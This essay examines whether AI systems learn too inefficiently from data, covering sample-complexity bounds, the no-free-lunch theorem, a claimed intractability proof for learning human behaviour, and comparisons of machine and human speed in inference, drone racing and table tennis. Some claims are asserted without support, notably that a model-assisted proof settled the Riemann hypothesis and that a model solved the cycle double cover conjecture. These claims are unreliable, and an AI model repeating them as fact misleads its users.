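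Chollet's definition also accounts for what a learner brings to the test, and Astra had trained on an enormous amount of text before it saw the first game. Vakde argues in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that anyone using ARC to measure data efficiency should ignore language models. Vakde's small network starts from random parameters and learns from about a thousand puzzles. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2.

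Scores on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard suggest how much pretraining matters. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69%. The system in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 87.22% with a 176-billion-parameter language model. Frieder attributes its score to a combination of many design choices, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. But a developer who wants a working system has no reason to exclude pretraining, since it is already done and can be reused for every later task.

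### From "inefficient" to "limited"

Inefficient learning limits what a system can learn only when the system needs more data than anyone can obtain. Otherwise it makes training more expensive, and Patel concedes that the expense may not matter much. He imagines a person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent developer. Nobody would pay to train such a person, because they could work on only one project at a time. But a model can work for many customers at once. If teaching it to reconcile accounts cost $100 million and people used the skill a billion times, the training would add ten cents per use. Patel therefore expects companies to automate common office tasks even with models that learn less efficiently than humans.

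Training costs much more per use when a task is rare. If people use a skill only a thousand times, $100 million of training comes to $100,000 per use. Often the training examples don't exist. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, points out that privacy prevents the recording of most psychotherapy sessions, and that important negotiations happen in private. Clinics could supply some of the missing data by recording sessions with their patients' consent. But if only 300 people have a disease, no developer can collect 10,000 cases of it.

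Tasks that change are difficult for learned systems because old examples become less useful. Bouchard gives the example of AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the highest league of the strategy game StarCraft II. He expects that a professional could lose a best-of-five match to it but win a best-of-hundred spread over a month, because the professional would find its weaknesses and AlphaStar would not adapt. Some top players suspect that this is why its win rate stopped rising, although the evidence is anecdotal. The same could happen in an office. If the rules for a tax form change every three months and collecting new examples takes six, the system will always be out of date. Faster chips would shorten the retraining but not the time needed to collect examples.

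Patel thinks that many jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems very different from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI makes them more useful. Bouchard went further, writing in November 2025 that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any academic field.

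That statement is now out of date. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, has since proved the Riemann hypothesis. Novelty is therefore not a barrier in itself. But mathematics suits machines unusually well, because a program can check a formal proof and a model can discard thousands of failed attempts without collecting new data from the world. A company negotiating a new kind of merger gets one attempt and may wait years to learn whether the terms were good.

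### Learning on the job

Most workplaces have their own systems, customers and unwritten habits, which a new employee picks up over the first few months. A deployed model normally can't learn them this way, because its parameters stay fixed while people use it. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Bouchard argues in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025) that language models have made no progress on six problems, including continual learning.

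Sutskever considers inefficient learning central. He thinks the terms "AGI" and "pretraining" led researchers to imagine a finished system that can already do every job, which no person can do. He would prefer to build something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", which would know little at first and learn to be a programmer or a doctor after deployment. Patel added that copies could learn different jobs and merge what they had learned until one model could do every job in the economy. Hinton also stresses this advantage of copies. Inefficient learning would make it harder for each copy to learn its job in the first place, because a copy that needs 10,000 examples of how one firm handles complaints may not see that many in a year.

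Developers can partly avoid the problem by having a model keep notes. In Frieder's system, an agent plays an unfamiliar game a few actions at a time and records in files the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. It can still consult these files when the game's history is too long for the model to read at once. None of the system's parameters are trained on the test games, yet it scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, using a single graphics processor for nine hours. Good record-keeping can matter as much as a better model. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6's scores by letting it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long sessions.

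Notes work best for knowledge that a worker could write down, such as which client dislikes phone calls. They may work less well for skills that come from practice and are hard to describe, such as reading an X-ray or shaping clay. The ARC games also favor note-taking because an agent can test a guess about the rules with its next move. In an office, a wrong guess may stay in the notes for months before anyone notices.

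### Opposite forecasts from the same gap

Researchers who think models learn inefficiently disagree about what happens next. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) expects a much better learning algorithm to be developed, because the human brain already runs one. He regards the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as roughly one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The whole brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome, yet human brains invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models lack it.

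He guesses that once researchers find it, they could train a human-level system from scratch on one gaming graphics card. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might then take at most 30 person-years of research. He estimates that all this will happen in "probably 5–25 years", though he adds that nobody really knows.

Bouchard infers from the same gap that AGI is far away, since nobody knows how to close it. In the essay, Bouchard puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000, and in a later note puts the chance by the end of 2034 below 1 in 5,000. These numbers fit poorly with Bouchard's argument that nobody can predict when basic research will succeed. At a constant yearly rate, a 1-in-5,000 chance over nine years would mean an average wait of about 45,000 years. Someone who had no idea when a discovery would come could not be so confident that it won't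 come in the next decade.

Byrnes's argument has a different weakness. The brain is proof that an efficient learning algorithm exists, but not that people will find it soon or that it will need little hardware. His guess that one graphics card would be enough rests largely on his own views about what the brain computes. One reader, replying to the Alignment Forum copy of *Foom and Doom 1*, expects a new method to work first at massive scale, and so predicts that a large cluster would be automating much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

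Byrnes also compared the missing algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted proof despite a million-dollar prize, and suggested that both might have an elegant answer that is hard to find. The proof with Claude's help shows that such a problem can be solved, but it also weakens his prediction that language models will only be a helpful tool in the search, like Google or a programming library. According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve data efficiency. If that works, inefficient learning will limit AI systems only until the automated researchers find a replacement. Bouchard thinks the plan cannot work, because research changes constantly and a system that needs so much data could not keep up. Patel leaves the question to a later essay.

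## Mathematical limits on learning from finite examples

Byrnes expects researchers to find a far more efficient way of learning, and Bouchard doubts they will soon. Mathematics limits what any method can learn from a given set of examples, though it can't settle that dispute. Some results support the claim about data and hardware, since a modest number of examples can be enough to choose among an enormous number of rules. In other cases no number of examples is enough, or the examples contain the answer but finding it takes too long.

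### A sufficient number of examples

Suppose a program has to learn to separate spam from other email. It starts with a list of candidate rules, which theorists call hypotheses, and one of them is exactly right. The program looks at m labelled emails, chosen at random, and picks any rule that gets all of them right. A standard result in Leslie Valiant's theory of learning, on which Sutskever based his estimate, gives a number of emails that is enough:

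m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε

H is the set of hypotheses, |H| is the number of hypotheses in it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The user chooses ε, the highest acceptable error rate on new emails, and δ, the acceptable risk that an unlucky sample leads the program to a rule with a higher error rate.

In the proof, a bad rule is one that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of emails. It gets a random email right with probability below 1 − ε, and all m test emails right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that at least one passes the test is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

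For 2^1000 hypotheses, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, ln|H| is only 693. If δ is 0.01, the other term adds 4.6. Dividing the total by 0.01 gives about 70,000 examples for an error of 1%, and dividing by 0.001 gives about 700,000 for an error of 0.1%. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many examples, while squaring the number of hypotheses only roughly doubles the number needed.

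The formula does not include processor speed, so a machine that runs a thousand times faster would process the 70,000 emails sooner without improving the guarantee.

That number of examples is enough, but a learner may do well with far fewer, because the number has to cover every possible mix of emails and the worst rule that passes the test. For large networks the formula is too loose to be useful, as Sutskever's estimate showed. For AlexNet and its training photographs, it guarantees only that the error rate is below about 110,000%, when the real rate was 15%.

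One reason for the gap is that the formula counts every setting of the parameters as a separate hypothesis, although many settings give nearly the same answers. It also allows for training to end at the worst setting that fits the examples, but training tends to find much better ones. A large image network can memorise photographs with randomly shuffled labels, and it then does no better than guessing on new photographs. When trained with the correct labels, the same network generalises. Since |H| is the same in both cases, counting hypotheses can't predict which will happen, and forecasters rely on fitted scaling laws instead.

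### No free lunch

The formula assumes that the right rule is on the list. Listing every possible rule would guarantee that. Suppose the spam program records only whether an email contains a link, mentions money and comes from a stranger. That makes eight kinds of email and 2^8, or 256, possible rules. After the program has seen labels for six of the eight kinds, four rules still fit those labels. For each of the two remaining kinds, two of the four rules label it "spam" and two label it "not spam", so the program has learned nothing about either kind.

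This is a small case of David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem for learning algorithms. Averaged over all possible rules, every learner does no better than a coin toss on cases it has not seen. To do better, a learner needs some reason to prefer one rule that fits its examples over another. This preference, called an inductive bias, is part of the learner's prior. AlexNet, for example, was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, so what it learns about an ear in one corner also applies in the others. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) gives such networks as an example of a bias that suits natural images.

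The usual reply to the no free lunch theorem is that real tasks are not a random sample of all possible tasks. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces some data. One line of code can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but almost every other string of that length needs a program about as long as itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. The shortest description of a task picked at random would likewise be about as long as a list of its answers.

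The data that people care about are rarely like that. The paper argues that real problems share a good deal of structure, that neural networks favour this structure, and that a preference for simple answers is enough to learn from simple data. The sample bound is consistent with this. There are 2^1000 programs of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters of code). A learner that could search all of them for one that fits the examples would need at most 70,000 examples to reach 1% error on any task that one of these programs performs perfectly.

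In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the blogger SE Gyges compares misuse of the theorem to a creationist argument. Creationists calculate how unlikely a protein is to form by chance and conclude that evolution could not have found it. But evolution modifies proteins that already work. The proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96% alike. Practical problems also resemble one another, so a method that works on one often works on others.

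Even so, the reply explains why learning works at all, not which tasks it will work on. Guerzhoy calls the success of learning from examples a contingent fact about the universe, an idea that goes back to David Hume. Anyone who claims that a network can or cannot learn some task therefore needs evidence about that task. For example, the structure that makes photographs learnable is no evidence that merger negotiations have a similar one.

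### Errors that more of the same data cannot fix

Some error remains however many examples a learner has. If 70% of patients with identical medical records recover, the best prediction for each is recovery, which will be wrong 30% of the time. If the system gives probabilities instead, its average log loss cannot fall below 0.61 nats, the value for a forecast of exactly 70%. With a billion more such records, the system could estimate the 70% more precisely but still could not tell which patients will recover. Statisticians call this irreducible error, and fitted scaling laws include a constant for it.

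The error is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. If a new blood test separates the patients who recover from those who don't, adding its result to the record removes the error. Irreducible error doesn't stop a machine from surpassing people, since a doctor with only the same record can't do better than 70% either. But a doctor who can examine the patient may know something that isn't in the record, and no amount of training on records would supply that information.

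Rare cases are a different problem, because more data would help but the amount needed can be enormous. If something happens once in 100,000 cases, a random set of 70,000 examples has about a 50% chance of not including it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it once or more, a learner needs 300,000 examples. The 1% error rate in the formula is also an average, so a system can meet it while failing on every rare case.

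One kind of rare event may not matter much, but a task such as driving has many. If there are a thousand kinds, each occurring once in 100,000 cases, together they make up 1% of the cases the system meets. After 70,000 examples, the system has still not seen about half of these kinds. It has to generalise to them from the kinds it has seen, and whether it can depends on how similar they are.

The formula also assumes that new cases come from the same mix as the training examples. When the mix changes between training and use, researchers call it distribution shift. For example, a driving system that fails whenever it snows and drives perfectly otherwise would have an error rate of 1% in a city where it snows on 1% of journeys. If the developer moved it to a city where it snows on 30% of journeys, its error rate would rise to 30%, although the system had not changed. Ten times as much data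 from the first city would contain more snow, but it would contain no trams if only the second city had them.

### When the answer is in the data but hard to find

Irreducible error, missing cases and shifts in the mix of cases are statistical limits, because the examples do not contain the answer. Other limits are computational, where the answer is in the examples but takes too long to find. Faster hardware can help directly with computational limits, but it can help with statistical limits only where it produces new examples, as in self-play.

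Sutskever could not get his networks to tell whether a string of digits contained an odd number of ones. A variant of this parity problem, in which only some of the digits count and the learner has to find out which, is computationally hard but statistically easy. If each string has 100 digits, there are 2^100 possible subsets. The formula gives about 7,400 examples for 1% error, but about 110 are enough to identify the subset exactly. A wrong subset gives the right answer only half the time, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets. After 110 examples, the chance that any wrong subset still fits is below one in a thousand.

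Checking the subsets one at a time would take trillions of years, and no realistic increase in computer speed would make it practical. But each example gives an equation whose unknowns are whether each digit counts, and a computer can solve these equations together by elimination, the method pupils learn for simultaneous equations. This takes about a million steps, or a thousandth of a second.

Neural network training relies on correlations between input and output, not on elimination. Parity lacks these correlations, so the examples provide almost no information about how to adjust the network's weights, even though they determine the answer.

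Elimination needs every label to be correct. If 10% are wrong, a few hundred examples still contain enough information to identify the subset, but elimination combines equations, so one wrong label spoils many of them. A computer can get round this by repeatedly picking 100 examples at random until it gets a set whose labels are all correct. Each try has about a 1 in 38,000 chance, so it would probably succeed within minutes. With strings of 1,000 digits, it would need 1,000 correct labels at once, and the chance of that is about 1 in 6 × 10^45. Better methods exist, but they also become too slow as the strings grow, and cryptographers have designed codes on the assumption that nobody will find a fast one.

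With this kind of growth, a constant speed-up achieves little. A machine 10,000 times faster, the illustrative ratio Yudkowsky and Soares use, could handle fewer than 90 extra digits in the same time. When all the labels are correct, the work of elimination grows only with the cube of the string's length, so the same machine could handle strings about 21 times as long.

The writer Ramez Naam has argued that smarter machines will gain little because many real problems become rapidly harder as they get larger. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that most proofs of hardness concern finding exact answers in the worst case. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, yet researchers have solved a problem with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

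People face the same limits. No one can solve a 1,000-digit parity problem with some wrong labels by hand, so a machine's failure to solve it doesn't make it worse than people. The essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that machines could outdo humanity just by having better rules of thumb than people have, and wouldn't need perfect solutions to hard problems. Chess and Go are computationally hard in their general forms, and machines play both far better than people do. A computational limit therefore counts against the claim about data and hardware only if people can avoid it.

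### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that there is such a limit. They argue that nobody can build a system with human-like cognition by training it on data, because the resources needed grow astronomically as situations become more complex. ScienceBlog quotes van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, as saying that there will never be enough computing power to create AGI this way. The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real one:

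- She can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, without errors or bias. Each pairs a situation with something a person might do in it.
- She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- A program that behaves as people do exists, because the proof grants that human thought is a form of computation.
- Her program has to choose suitable behaviour only slightly more often than chance, and her method is allowed to fail most of the time.

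In symbols, each situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of behaviours that suit the situation. Dr. Ingenia's algorithm A has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here ε(n) is a margin above chance, not the error rate in the earlier formula. It may shrink as n grows, but no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of n, such as 1/n². If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours suit a situation, chance is 1%, and for situations of 100 bits, choosing a suitable behaviour 1.01% of the time could be enough.

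The proof shows that a fast solution to this task would also solve a problem already known to be hard. In that problem, the solver receives examples that each pair a string of bits with a single bit. Either a small, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance, and the solver must say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows only as a power of n. Like most such results, his relies on the widely held but unproven assumption that some problems with quickly checkable answers have no quick solution.

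Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it several times on Hirahara's examples and test each resulting program on new ones. If the best program clearly beat chance, a perfect program must exist. Otherwise, a perfect program almost certainly doesn't exist. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible, so Dr. Ingenia can't have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system developers might build in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it seems. They extend the argument to separate abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. Van Rooij uses conversation as an example because a remark may depend on something a person heard fifteen minutes or half a lifetime ago. According to Gyges, the paper estimates that a fifteen-minute conversation has about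 10^270 possible situations.

### What the proof covers

Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a gap between the proof and the claim. When the paper describes Dr. Ingenia's task, the symbol 𝒟 stands for the pattern of human behaviour, but in the proof it stands for any pattern that a reasonably fast program could generate. The proof needs the broader meaning because Hirahara's examples can come from any such pattern. A method that learned human behaviour well might fail on Hirahara's examples, in which case it would not solve his problem and there would be no contradiction.

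Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would work with "recognising ImageNet photographs" in place of human-like cognition, yet AlexNet learned that task. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that small problems may be solvable, which could cover photographs of a fixed size. But the proof would also apply to a much simpler task that Guerzhoy mentions, separating dark images from light ones by average brightness, which remains easy however large the images are.

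The proof establishes that no fast method can learn every rule that a small, fast program could follow. As Guerzhoy notes, theorists have known results of this kind since Valiant's work in 1984. Such results do not show that any particular task is hard. For example, deciding whether all the yes-or-no conditions in a list can hold at once is hard in general, but easy if no condition involves more than two variables.

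Human behaviour is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves contains almost no illegal ones, and a record of their speech contains very little random noise. Gyges similarly argues that nearly all of the 10^270 situations are nonsense that no sensible algorithm would consider. There are also far too many possible messages for a phone's autocorrect to check one by one, but it still does better than chance.

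The proof might still work if human behaviour is varied enough to include the hard cases. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that people can reason about anything and, with pen and paper, can in principle carry out any computation. Records of a person following a sufficiently complicated procedure might then be impossible to learn from. Guerzhoy answers that people who carry out long procedures write down intermediate steps, and that learning may become much easier if the data include them. Even the hidden parity problem becomes trivial if one worked example shows which digits the person counted. If the data leave out the steps, the task may no longer be a natural one. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but a machine doesn't need to do that to be as capable as the person.

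The theorem therefore does not cover structured human behaviour. Extending it would require a precise mathematical description of that behaviour, which doesn't exist. Assuming ideal conditions doesn't extend it either. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable with perfect data, it must be at least as hard with real data, but they also made the task harder by requiring a method that works for every pattern instead of only the human one.

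The performance of language models also counts against van Rooij and colleagues' statement that existing systems fail to meet even Dr. Ingenia's low standard. Random guessing among 100,000 tokens would find the one right token 0.001% of the time. Language models correctly predict the next token of newly written human text far more often than that. Van Rooij and colleagues reply to such successes that AI systems look human-like only in undemanding tests. That may be a fair criticism of claims that a model thinks like a person, but it doesn't explain how a model could so easily beat chance on a task where doing so is supposed to be intractable. Results at the input lengths people have tried can't refute a theorem about how difficulty grows with length, but they do undermine its application to today's systems.

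Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. If no physical process could produce human-level language in a reasonable time, then its appearance on Earth was either almost impossibly lucky or a sign that supposedly hard problems have fast solutions. The argument works better against the general idea that human-level minds are too hard to produce than against the theorem, because evolution did not learn from records of human behaviour.

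None of this proves that human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. He finds that many objections to language models, once stated precisely, amount to the claim that the models can't learn some ability from a feasible amount of data. Without a proof, such claims depend on evidence, which can change quickly. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that completing "Three plus five equals" was probably beyond any model trained only on text, but OpenAI's GPT-3 could do such sums the same year.

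Van Rooij and Guest have not changed their minds, and in a later paper, announced in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, they warn that research on AI models can never replace the study of human thought. Their warning could be right even if the theorem doesn't apply, because a system can do the same task as a person through a different process. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a program can play chess, where the board and the rules are fixed.

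## How much faster silicon is, and when speed decides the outcome

No theorem rules out a learned system that matches people, so it matters how much faster than a brain such a system would run. Bostrom's comparison of neurons with processor clocks gives a ratio of ten million. Language models in 2026 have been measured producing text about ten to a few thousand times faster than people, with most services near the bottom of that range.

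### From clock ticks to tokens

A processor's clock is a regular signal that times each step its circuits take. The clock in the A100, a graphics processor (GPU) that Nvidia sells for AI, ticks about 1.4 billion times per second. Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, argues that one tick is too short for any useful work. The chip needs about 30 ticks to fetch a number from its nearest memory and 200 to 350 from the next level.

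Language models spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, which computes the weighted sums for a whole layer of units at once. Delays like these mean that an A100 takes 4.5 microseconds, or about 6,300 ticks, to do even a tiny matrix multiplication. One large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that have to happen in sequence, so the time per token is

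100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds

At 50 tokens per second, each token takes 20 milliseconds, or 28 million clock ticks. The GPU can serve many users in that time, which raises its throughput. But no user gets tokens any sooner, because a model must generate each token before it can start on the next.

Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which 2024 models thought faster than people. He preferred to compare total computation. By his estimate, a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, about as many as Nvidia's H100, and a model needed 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token. Hardware with a brain's capacity could therefore produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. One reader objected that the figure for a chip measures the results it delivers, while the figure for the brain measures its internal activity, and that a machine might get the same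 results with far less internal work.

The 100 microseconds in the calculation is also how long a multiplication takes when the chip is used efficiently, and it could be shorter. If each multiplication took only 4.5 microseconds, a token would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model would produce about 1,100 per second. To reach that speed, a provider would have to split the model across many GPUs and leave most of their capacity idle.

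### Why adding chips stops helping

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, works out how far this splitting can go. To produce a token, the GPUs have to read the model's parameters from memory. With more GPUs, each has less to read. But the GPUs also have to combine their partial results several times per layer, and this takes longer as their number grows. In a simplified version of his model,

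time per token = 2Lrt(√N − 1) + P/(NB)

Here N is the number of GPUs, L is the number of layers, r is the number of times the GPUs combine results in each layer, and t is the time one message takes, about a microsecond. P is the size of the parameters in bytes, and B is the number of bytes a GPU can read per second. The formula assumes that the network between GPUs can carry any amount of data and that the provider serves just enough users at once for arithmetic to take as long as reading.

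Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters that take up 140 gigabytes. It has 80 layers, r is 4, and an H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second. The formula then gives these results:

| GPUs | Reading parameters | Combining results | Tokens per second | Cost per token (cheapest possible = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 1.2 ms | 156 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 236 | 2.6 |
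| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 | 15 |

A hundred GPUs are hardly faster than eight and cost about twelve times as much per token. Speed peaks at 26 GPUs of this kind. In 2024 the fastest GPU-based provider served this model at about 150 tokens per second, so the formula's limit is roughly right.

### Hardware built for speed

Different hardware can raise the limit by reading parameters or sending messages faster. An engineer who works on AI chips made this objection in reply to Erdil's 2024 post. A machine could have one multiplier per parameter, just as the brain has separate physical parts for every connection. The engineer estimated that such a machine could run a network about a million times faster than a brain. For a model with 175 billion parameters, it would need 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 has.

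Erdil replied that a machine with 10¹⁵ multipliers, enough for a network the size of a brain, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes over three microseconds to travel a kilometre, so the whole machine could take at most about 300,000 steps per second in unison. The engineer proposed dividing it into thousands of chips with optical links, each running at full speed, but conceded that companies would not build such a machine because slower hardware shared among many users earns more.

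Companies have since built less extreme versions. Cerebras, a California chipmaker, turns an entire silicon wafer into one chip the size of a dinner plate and keeps the model's parameters in memory on the chip. *Cerebras* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) puts the speed of that memory at 21 petabytes per second, thousands of times as fast as the memory GPUs rely on. VentureBeat (2026) reported that in May 2026 the company was running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, at 981 tokens per second.

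Kimi uses only 32 billion of its parameters for any one token, which comes to 16 gigabytes. An H100 would take about five milliseconds to read them, and a Cerebras wafer less than one microsecond. Cerebras also uses speculative decoding, in which a quick method predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, so some of the sequential work is done in parallel.

The median provider of the same model was 23 times slower, at about 43 tokens per second. Erdil's figure of 50 is therefore still close to the typical speed, though it is no longer the maximum.

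The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded even higher speeds for smaller models. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a reduced version of an OpenAI coding model, passed 1,200 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware in February. The same month, the Canadian company Taalas released a chip with Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits. The chip produces 17,000 tokens per second, though the model has only 8 billion parameters and dates from 2024.

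The Taalas chip allows a rough comparison with neurons. It takes 59 microseconds per token to run a 32-layer model, or less than two microseconds per layer. Feldman allowed five milliseconds for one neural step, about 2,700 times as long. If matching a neuron takes seven layers, as the simulation of a rat's brain cell suggested, the ratio falls to about 400. Both ratios are far below ten million, and the model is much too small to do most of what people do.

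### Tokens, words and bits

People read English at about 240 words per minute, and the recommended pace for a spoken presentation is 160. At 1.3 tokens per word, that is 5.2 tokens per second for reading and 3.5 for speaking.

| System | Tokens per second | Compared with reading | Compared with speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, median provider | 43 | 8 times | 12 times |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 190 times | 280 times |
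| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 1,200 | 230 times | 350 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B on the Taalas chip | 17,000 | 3,300 times | 4,900 times |

Speed can also be compared by information rate. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For example, an advanced typist types two words, or ten characters, per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

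People process information at similar rates in very different activities. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 per second. Zheng and Meister also give 10 bits per second for a professional StarCraft player and 28 to 45 for reading. The eye's light-sensitive cells, by contrast, can send more than a billion bits per second.

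By the same accounting, a token carries about 3.8 bits, so Kimi on Cerebras produces about 3,800 bits per second, 380 times the human rate. The Taalas chip produces about 65,000 bits per second, 6,500 times the human rate. Zheng and Meister expected that people would one day have to keep off roads built for machines that think at kilobits per second, just as snails should keep off highways. Jack Clark quoted the passage in *Import AI 384* and called the difference between human and machine speed the best argument for AI risk.

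But these rates count only the choices that appear in the output. A chess player who thinks hard for twenty minutes and picks one of 30 legal moves produces fewer than five bits, or about 0.004 per second. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate also leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he said, though he accepted the low figure for conscious tasks.

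Tokens don't measure thought either. People do much of their thinking without words, so how fast they speak is a poor measure of how fast they reason. A model may need thousands of tokens to solve a problem that a person solves by noticing something in a diagram, and a weak model can produce tokens quickly without solving it. Erdil pointed out that GPT-4 took longer per token than GPT-3.5 but finished hard tasks sooner because its tokens were better. Willison saw the same trade-off when he asked two OpenAI models to draw a pelican on a bicycle. Codex-Spark was much faster than the full model but drew a clearly worse pelican.

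The time to finish a task at a given quality is a fairer measure. Suppose a model on Cerebras writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem that takes an engineer ten minutes. At 981 tokens per second it needs 51 seconds, so it is about 12 times as fast as the engineer, not 280. Waiting for tools to run reduces the advantage further. If a coding agent spends a minute writing a program and a minute running tests, generating tokens 20 times faster cuts the total from 120 seconds to 63, less than a twofold speedup.

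Customers will still pay for modest gains in speed. Anthropic charged six times the usual price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that it advertised as 2.5 times faster. Xie and colleagues report that their firm, SemiAnalysis, spent 80% of its AI budget on that version in April 2026, and that many of its engineers refused to move to the newer Opus 4.7 because it had no fast mode. Those engineers valued speed more than a better model, at least once the model was good enough for their work.

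### When speed becomes quality

Speed can improve an answer only if there is a deadline, because a faster system can then take more steps before time runs out.

Chess in the 1990s shows how this can happen. Readers debating Erdil's 2024 post agreed that programs on home computers in 1997 played below the level of the best humans at normal time limits. Erdil thought the same programs would have matched top players with far more time, which a supercomputer had in effect given IBM's Deep Blue. One reader replied that extra time helped people more. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, experts analysed the most promising lines very deeply, while programs spent most of their time on bad moves.

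In sports and real-time games, the deadline can be a fraction of a second, so a machine can win by responding before a person could or by choosing better actions. Results from ordinary matches usually mix these two advantages.

### Drones and table tennis

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) raced Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, against three champion pilots on an indoor course with seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, beating the best human time by half a second. It took about 40 milliseconds to react to what it sensed, while expert pilots take about 220.

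Swift's faster reactions let it take off 120 milliseconds before the pilots on average. But over a whole race it also flew a shorter line and stayed closer to the limits of its motors. Kaufmann's team thought Swift planned further ahead than the pilots, who seemed to look only one gate ahead. Most of its ten losses came from collisions, and it was simply slower in only two. Racing against the clock on a fixed course also suits a machine because little changes from one lap to the next. Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues (2026), in *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*, note that human opponents had hardly any effect on the conditions Swift faced.

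Swift carried motion sensors, while the human pilots it raced could see their drones' video but could not feel them accelerate. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human pilots in Abu Dhabi with a view closer to theirs. *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship*, in the university's newspaper Delta, reports that the drone used a single forward-facing camera and reached 95.8 kilometres per hour. At that speed a drone covers almost six metres in the 220 milliseconds that a pilot needs to react. Delta describes a knockout tournament against human finalists, but the organisers' account, ADMO's *A2RL X DCL Autonomous Drone Championship advances global expertise*, describes a win over one leading pilot. The race confirmed that a drone can win without better cameras, but not how much of the win came from faster reactions.

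Table tennis is a harder test, because the opponent tries to make each ball unpredictable. Dürr's team at Sony AI built a robot arm called Ace, which follows the ball with nine cameras around the court and measures its spin with three more. The team trained Ace's rally play entirely in simulation. According to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace*, Ace responds in 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. A ball moving at 20 metres per second travels about 40 centimetres before Ace responds. It travels 4.6 metres, more than the length of the table, before an elite player does, so human players have to predict much of its path.

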